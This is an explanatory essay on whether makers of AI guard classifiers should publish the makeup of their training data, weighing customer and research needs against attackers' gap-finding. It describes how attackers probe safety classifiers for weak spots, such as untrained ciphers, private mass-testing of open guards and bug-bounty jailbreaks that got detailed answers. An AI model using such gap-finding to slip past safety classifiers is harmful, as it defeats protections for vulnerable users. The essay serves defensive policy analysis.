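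EU rules require developers to publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training content. The form gives three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI ticked the highest range for GPT-6 Astra and named broad types of content, such as web pages, technical documents and source code. In *Claude Opus 5*, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades Anthropic's training-data summaries C and D+ and finds that they mostly describe the data in general terms. A similar form for guard models would be of little use to the charity unless it required much more detail.

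### The case for withholding the data

An attacker could use a detailed breakdown to look for gaps. If a developer reported thousands of examples for one cipher and none for another, the second would be an obvious one to try first. Sharma and colleagues say they omitted details of their method to protect the system's security.

Hiding the category counts protects open guards less than it protects Anthropic's classifiers. Anyone can download Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or Qwen3Guard and look for weak spots by testing thousands of prompts in private. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own servers, where each attempt leaves a record and the company can respond. The developers of open guards may have other reasons to withhold data, such as licences or its commercial value.

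Secrecy gives even Anthropic only limited protection. The bug-bounty participants had a description of the system but not its training data, and some still got detailed answers. A determined attacker can find a gap through trial and error, although a published list would shorten the search.

Publishing the text itself can also be dangerous. Detailed replies about chemical weapons might help somebody make one, and successful jailbreaks could be reused against other models. This is a strong reason to withhold such examples, but it doesn't apply to a table of counts, which contains no instructions.

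### The case for disclosure

Keeping training data secret also hides its faults from people who would report them. Open data let researchers measure disagreement over WildGuardMix's labels and trace prompts that recur across academic datasets. Llama Guard 2's training set was not open, so readers depended on Meta to find and report its overlap with the BeaverTails test set.

Customers have a more practical interest. If the charity knew that a guard's training data had no Thai examples of self-harm, it could collect some, choose another guard or send more conversations to a counsellor. Without that information, it might discover the gap only after the guard missed a message from someone in danger.

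Published counts can create a bad incentive, though, because a developer that wanted to look thorough could fill an empty category with a thousand paraphrases of one prompt. Reporting the number of seeds and the effective number of clusters would make this repetition harder to hide, but a developer could still choose an encoder that makes its data look more diverse.

### Ways to disclose part of the data

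The simplest compromise is to publish counts without the examples, including counts for combinations of language and topic, such as self-harm in Thai. A developer worried about attackers could report ranges, or fill a gap before publishing the figures that would reveal it. Merging small groups into "other" would also hide the gaps, but it would remove the information the charity needs.

A developer could also publish results on a separate test for each category and language. Customers would learn more about the guard's performance from these results than from the makeup of its training data, and the developer would reveal less about how it built the guard. The test examples should come from a different source than the training data, and some should stay private so that nobody can train on them. Qwen has released test data that includes human-labeled replies from reasoning models, so others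 can repeat that part of its evaluation.

Such tests need to be fairly large. Measuring a recall of about 91 percent to within 5 points takes around 130 harmful examples. Qwen3Guard has nine categories for prompts, and its report names 13 languages. Testing every combination of category and language at that precision would take about 15,000 harmful prompts, plus benign ones to measure false positives. Labelling 15,000 prompts by hand is a lot of work, but that is only about 1 percent of the size of the training set.

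A third option is to let outside evaluators inspect the data under confidentiality. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, for attacking versions of their classifiers, but the acknowledgement doesn't mention any inspection of the training data. Evaluators with access could count combinations, read random samples and check whether the data contained anything similar to their own successful attacks. They could publish a finding such as "every category has at least 500 distinct seeds in each supported language" without releasing any of the text.

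Sensitive access of this kind has some precedent. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card, outside evaluators may test versions of a model with and without harmlessness training. But readers would have to trust evaluators whose access depends on the developer, and a short inspection could miss errors that appear only in one language or specialist subject.

Inspection suits weapons classifiers best, because both the examples and a detailed list of gaps could help an attacker. For an open guard that covers everyday harms, the developer could publish test results and counts of training examples by language and type of harm with much less risk. If the guard did poorly on Thai self-harm messages, the charity would know not to rely on it, and could use the counts to help judge whether more training examples were likely to fix the problem.
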